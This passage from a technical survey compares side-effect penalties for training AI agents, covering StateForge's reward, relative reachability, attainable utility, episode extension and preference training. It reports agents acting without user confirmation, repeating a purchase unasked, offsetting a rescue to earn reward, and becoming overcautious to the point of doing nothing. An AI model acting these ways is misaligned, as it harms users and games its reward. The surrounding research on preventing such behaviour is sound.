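StateForge, the system for simulated business tools, trains agents with a reward of this general kind. Fei and colleagues use a fraction instead of a subtraction:

$$R_{\text{goal}} = \frac{M}{C + U}$$

$C$ is the number of changes the task requires, $M$ is the number of those the agent made correctly, and $U$ measures everything else it changed. Deleting a whole record counts as one change for each entry in it. This fraction makes up 90% of the reward, and the remaining 10% is for correctly formatted replies.

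The egg game requires two changes, heating the egg and moving it to the countertop. The fraction is 2/2 = 1 for the clean success, 2/4 = 0.5 for the success with two side effects, and 0 for the agent that touched nothing. It can't be negative, so doing nothing never scores higher than trying. But an agent that makes none of the required changes gets 0 however many other changes it makes. The penalty for a side effect also shrinks as the task requires more changes. One unrequested change lowers the score by a third when the task requires two changes, and by less than 5% when it requires twenty.

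The program identifies the changes a task requires by running a reference solution and recording the difference between the first and last states. An audit then checks that the instruction asks for each recorded change or makes it necessary. Without the audit, if a reference player in ALFWorld left a drawer open, the target would include the open drawer, and an agent that closed it would lose credit.

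ALFWorld would need one more adjustment because its tasks can have several correct outcomes. For example, a task may accept any egg on any countertop. StateForge compares each run with a single target, and Fei and colleagues leave support for multiple acceptable outcomes to future work.

Reinforcement learning with this reward didn't reduce success on the benchmarks tested. After imitation training, it raised the smaller model's average on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, from 85.3% to 91.2%, and the larger model's from 90.6% to 91.7%. Accuracy on a shopping benchmark rose by just under a point for both models. But the main experiments didn't include a run without the penalty, so they don't show what the penalty contributed or how many side effects it prevented.

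### Penalties that need no list of harms

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)*, proposed giving automated planners two kinds of constraint to limit side effects. A "dont-disturb" constraint protects a condition and overrides the planner's goal. A "restore" constraint requires the planner to put a condition back after changing it, unless that conflicts with the goal. The designer of a household task might use "dont-disturb" to prevent broken plates and "restore" to get doors closed again, since an agent often has to open a door to do its job.

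Someone still has to write down the conditions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a general penalty that would work without such a list. At each step, their agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the current state deviates from it, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

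Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, counts the options that the agent has closed off. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It equals 1 if the agent is already there and shrinks by a factor $\gamma_r$ for every step that the quickest route takes. (With chance events, it is the best average of this quantity.) Then

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big).$$

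The sum covers all possible states $S$ and counts only losses. Turner and colleagues proposed a related measure in 2019, attainable utility preservation. It replaces the states with $n$ reward functions, which stand for things an agent might be asked to do, and averages how much the agent's prospects on each have changed:

$$d_{AU} = \frac{|V_1(s_t) - V_1(s'_t)| + \dots + |V_n(s_t) - V_n(s'_t)|}{n}$$

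$V_i(s)$ is the most reward of type $i$ that the agent could collect from state $s$. The absolute value means gains in ability count as well as losses.

In a two-state example, a fridge is either closed or open, one command switches between the states, and $\gamma_r = 0.95$. Opening the fridge lowers the reachability of "closed" from 1 to 0.95, so $d_{RR} = 0.05/2 = 0.025$. If the two states are instead "plate intact" and "plate broken", and nobody can mend the plate, breaking it lowers the reachability of "intact" from 1 to 0, so $d_{RR} = 1/2 = 0.5$, twenty times as much. Attainable utility, with one reward for reaching each state, gives 0.05 for opening the fridge and 0.525 for breaking the plate. Both measures are much higher for the broken plate, even though nobody listed plates as objects to protect.

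Without discounting ($\gamma_r = 1$), leaving the fridge open would incur no penalty, because the agent can always close it again. Heating the egg would incur a large penalty if, as in Wong and colleagues' description, no action ever makes a hot object cold. Krakovna and colleagues discuss this kind of case using an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. They rely on $\beta$ to balance rewards and penalties: the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the benefit of saving a few steps by walking through a vase should not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

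#### What to compare with

The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. Using the starting state as the baseline penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test worlds, a sushi dish travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer, and the penalty leads the agent to take the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it.

They also considered comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted. This can produce offsetting. For example, an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to be smashed because the vase would have broken without the agent.

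Their preferred baseline, stepwise inaction, is what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for each effect, when it causes it, and undoing the effect later doesn't cancel the penalty. In experiments on small grid worlds, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided the bad incentives when combined with this baseline.

For a fridge door, however, it is a drawback that undoing an action does not cancel its penalty. In the two-state example, opening the door incurs a penalty of 0.025. Closing it afterwards adds another 0.025, because "open" has become harder to reach than if the agent had done nothing. An agent that closes the door is therefore penalized twice as much as one that leaves it open. In ALFWorld, where nothing changes by itself, simply comparing the first and last states gives a better incentive.

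The general measures are also hard to compute in a kitchen. The room in the printed egg game has 24 doors and drawers, which can be open or closed in $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, combinations, even without counting the objects. An approximation would have to sample states or rewards.

According to Kovalenko and Redchych, research on side effects in language-model agents has mostly dealt with evaluation instead of training. StateForge is an exception. In Krakovna and colleagues' terms, it combines the starting-state baseline with a plain count of changes.

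### Letting the episode continue

If the game ends the moment the egg touches the countertop, the agent has no time to clean up afterward, even if the reward penalizes side effects in the final state. A designer could let the game run for, say, ten more commands after the agent reaches the goal, or until it issues a "done" command, and then grade the final state.

Extra time does little without a penalty. If the reward checks only that a hot egg is still on the countertop at the end, the agent has a reason not to pick it up again but no reason to close the fridge. With a penalty of 1 per open door, the agent in the printed game could declare itself done after its tenth command and get 10 − 2 = 8, or use four more commands to close both doors and get 10. GRPO would favor tidying. With GiGPO's discount, the later 10 is worth $10 \times 0.95^4 \approx 8.15$, so tidying is still slightly better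 than stopping. With the same discount but a penalty of 0.9 per door, stopping at once would be worth 8.2, and the agent would learn to leave the doors open.

Continuing an episode after the agent succeeds also exposes damage it does later. In one run from Kovalenko and Redchych's study, an agent correctly confirmed and made a purchase in a simulated shop. When the user complained about the wording of its answer, the agent placed the same order two more times. If the episode had ended with the first purchase, it would have counted as a success with no side effects.

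Ten extra commands would add a moderate amount of computation. A GiGPO agent needs 14.7 commands for an average game, so the game would become about two thirds longer. Adding a "done" command would lose more games, because an agent that uses it too early turns a possible success into a failure, as happened when Lu and colleagues gave ALFWorld agents a way to exit.

Some agents already train in episodes that can continue after the goal is reached, although the usual ALFWorld training programs stop at that point. In StateForge, the agent ends the episode with a final reply, and the reward depends on the state at that time. An agent that has made all the required changes can therefore still lose credit by carrying on, or gain it by undoing a mistake. StateForge's imitation data includes runs in which the program deliberately spoils a completed change and the agent has to repair it. In the office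 tasks that Ritchie and colleagues used, the agent also decides when to finish.

#### Giving hazards time to develop

ALFWorld has no spoilage, so ten more commands wouldn't spoil any food. A designer could add a clock and a rule that food goes bad after the fridge has stood open for an hour. When the agent output "done", the program would advance the clock to the next morning and check whether the milk had spoiled. The reward could then depend on the spoilage itself instead of using the open door as a proxy.

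This would distinguish an open fridge full of milk from an open empty one, which score the same under a count of open doors. But someone would have to write a rule for every hazard, and a harm without a rule would never occur in the simulation. A long delay also makes it harder to work out which command caused the harm.

The nearest example comes from business simulation. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* studies agents that have to prepare for lost customers and supply problems over a simulated quarter of trading. It trains Qwen3.8-27B in episodes that start from states saved on mornings in the middle of a quarter, so the consequences of earlier decisions are present without replaying the earlier days. A household version could start episodes in saved kitchens where an earlier agent had left the fridge open.

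### Training on examples of bad calls

Kovalenko and Redchych tried to teach carefulness with examples of mistakes. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate correct runs in their simulated office. In that office, the share of tasks in which the model changed something unrelated fell from 10.2% to 0%, and success rose from 53% to 99%.

The second stage used 7,580 pairs of examples. The examples in each pair share the same conversation, but one continues with a good next turn and the other with a bad one. In one kind of pair, the good turn asks before deleting a meeting and the bad turn deletes it straight away. The experiment compared three ways of training on the pairs. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the bad turn, negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers it but prevents runaway changes, and DPO raises the probability of the good turn relative to the bad one. A control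 model got the same amount of extra training on correct runs only.

The table shows results on 547 tasks in an online shop. None of the models had trained on the shop's tools. An unconfirmed call is one that made a payment, cancellation or refund without the user's agreement.

| Model | Success | Tasks with unrelated changes | Unconfirmed calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74.4% | 2.2% | 7 |
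| Imitation only | 82.6% | 7.7% | 24 |
| Control | 83.7% | 5.9% | 24 |
| With unlikelihood | 62.9% | 20.7% | 16 |
| With NPO | 71.3% | 2.6% | 16 |
| With DPO | 67.1% | 1.5% | 5 |

Imitation made the model more successful in the shop but less careful. DPO reduced the number of unconfirmed calls to 5 but lowered the success rate by more than 16 percentage points. None of the three methods beat the control's success rate in the shop or on a harder set of office tasks.

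Some of the damage came from the model applying lessons too widely. In one kind of bad example, an agent completed five tasks one by one when a single call would have been enough. After unlikelihood training, the model's success at adding several products to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

An earlier attempt failed because the training program also suppressed the marker that closes a tool call, which good calls need too. Two of the resulting models left 29 to 68% of their calls unclosed, and the training curves did not show the problem.

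The study is a limited test of learning from harmful calls. Only three of its 19 kinds of mistake directly concern side effects: acting without confirmation, repeating an action such as sending an email, and changing something without reading it first. Each kind is limited to 400 pairs, so these three make up at most 1,200 of the 7,580 pairs. Most of the others concern wrong arguments, wasted calls and needless refusals.

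Kovalenko and Redchych also tried better positive examples. Adding each tool's effect to its description reduced unconfirmed calls in the shop only from 24 to 19. Adding tasks in which the right answer was to decline made Falcon3-3B, another small model, stop acting almost entirely, so imitation led to the same do-nothing solution as a penalty. Its average fell from 6.2 calls per shop task to 0.01. It committed no violations, but its success rate dropped from 35.4% to 17.4%.

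None of these models was trained with reinforcement learning. Kovalenko and Redchych suggest using their checking program as a reward in future work. The program already fails the agent on any task in which it changes something unrelated, so the reward would include this frame condition from the start.

### Planners trained with safety rules

Two closely related projects have used GRPO to train language models to write robot plans under formal safety rules. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan and colleagues) uses four classic planning problems, such as loading cars onto a ferry that must never carry too many. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four and adds household tasks.

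A program checks each plan and puts it in one of five categories. In *SLoSa*, the rewards are:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable plan | −1 |
| Impossible action | −0.9 to −0.7 |
| Broken safety rule | −0.6 to −0.4 |
| Safe plan that misses the goal | −0.3 to −0.1 |
| Safe success | 1 |

Within a range, plans that get closer to the goal score higher. A plan that reaches the goal by breaking a rule always scores below a safe failure, whereas the subtraction with $\lambda = 1$ gave an untidy success 8 points and a harmless failure none. The reward can still favor too much caution, because a safe plan that makes no progress gets −0.2. If the only alternative is a gamble between safe success and a violation that scores −0.5, the gamble has a higher expected reward only when it succeeds more than 20% of the time.

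Both projects started with imitation training on verified plans, which helps the model avoid that trap. The next table shows what GRPO added. Success means reaching the goal without breaking a rule, and the *SafeGen-LLM* figures are averages over the four problems.

| Project and model | Success, before → after GRPO | Broken safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| *SafeGen-LLM*, Qwen3-14B | 87.0% → 95.5% | 4.0% → 0.5% |
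| *SafeGen-LLM*, Llama-8B | 72.0% → 85.5% | 6.5% → 2.0% |
| *SLoSa*, Qwen3-4B | 59.0% → 70.5% | 0.5% → 0.5% |
| *SLoSa*, Llama-8B | 62.0% → 74.0% | 1.0% → 0.0% |
| *SLoSa*, Qwen3-14B | 67.0% → 76.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

Either success and safety improved together, or safety was already close to perfect. Neither project used GRPO to train a comparison model on goals alone, so the results don't show whether the safety rules reduced success.

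The most informative comparison is between two models that Xu and colleagues trained at the imitation stage. One learned from ordinary plans made without safety rules, and the other from plans for problems in which a rule ruled out the obvious solution. Of the first model's plans that reached the goal, 80% broke a rule stated in the prompt, compared with 0.8% of the second's. The 80% is high partly because the tests deliberately use rules that conflict with the obvious plan. Still, the comparison is good evidence that a planner can learn to reach goals without learning to respect constraints, and that suitable examples can fix this.

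For the household tests, Xu and colleagues adapted ALFWorld and a similar simulator, VirtualHome. Imitation substantially improved success, and GRPO improved it further. The adapted ALFWorld is much easier to plan in than the original, because the model sees the full state of the room and writes one whole plan without feedback. The safety rules printed in the paper are rather artificial. In one task the agent must put a laptop on a table before it places a clock, and in another it must open the fridge before picking up the salmon. Neither rule requires it to close the fridge afterwards, so success on these tasks isn't evidence of tidiness.

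Robots trained only by imitation succeed less often when safety requires extra work. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025) compares tasks in which a robot must first remove a hazard with versions that have none. Having to remove the hazard lowered the rate of safe success by 50 and 59 percentage points in two watering tasks and by 20 points in a task involving a light.

#### A separate safety model

Other researchers leave the planner's reward unchanged and train a second model to detect hazards. *HomeGuard* (2026) uses GRPO to train a household hazard detector, with rewards for correctly deciding whether a scene is safe and for identifying the right safety principle. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses imitation to train small models to judge whether a proposed action is dangerous in the scene shown by a camera image. For example, if a plant sits above a power strip, watering the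 plant is dangerous but moving the power strip away is not.

A guard of this kind can block a harmful action even if the planner was trained only on task success. Omissions are harder to catch. When an agent leaves the fridge open, each command, such as walking to the microwave or heating the egg, is harmless on its own. The guard would have to track that the door is open and stop the agent from walking away. It also requires running a second model, and its false alarms interrupt tasks that were going well.

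### Which changes should count

An agent can't search a closed drawer without opening it. A penalty based only on the first and last states doesn't count this if the agent closes the drawer again, but one applied at every step would penalize the search itself.

Some lasting changes are also unavoidable, such as removing the alarm clock that the player is still holding when the game ends. Penalizing these changes slightly reduces the reward advantage of succeeding over doing nothing.

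Under every remedy, someone must still decide how much each change matters. A flat one-point penalty treats leaving a fridge open the same as moving a plate ten centimeters. StateForge's count of entries is no better a measure of harm, since deleting a long note would be penalized more than altering one digit in a patient's dose. Kovalenko and Redchych classify tools by their consequences and count sending an email as irreversible because the recipients may have read it. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues chose the hazards in SafetyALFRED from common kitchen accidents. Relative reachability avoids such lists, but the designer still chooses $\beta$ and which details the state records.

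The people in the home may also disagree with the designer about which side effects matter. Someone who leaves a cupboard open to air it doesn't want the agent to shut it. Xu and colleagues state each safety rule in the prompt, which would let users set their own. But users would then have to anticipate problems, such as the agent leaving the fridge open, before they happened.
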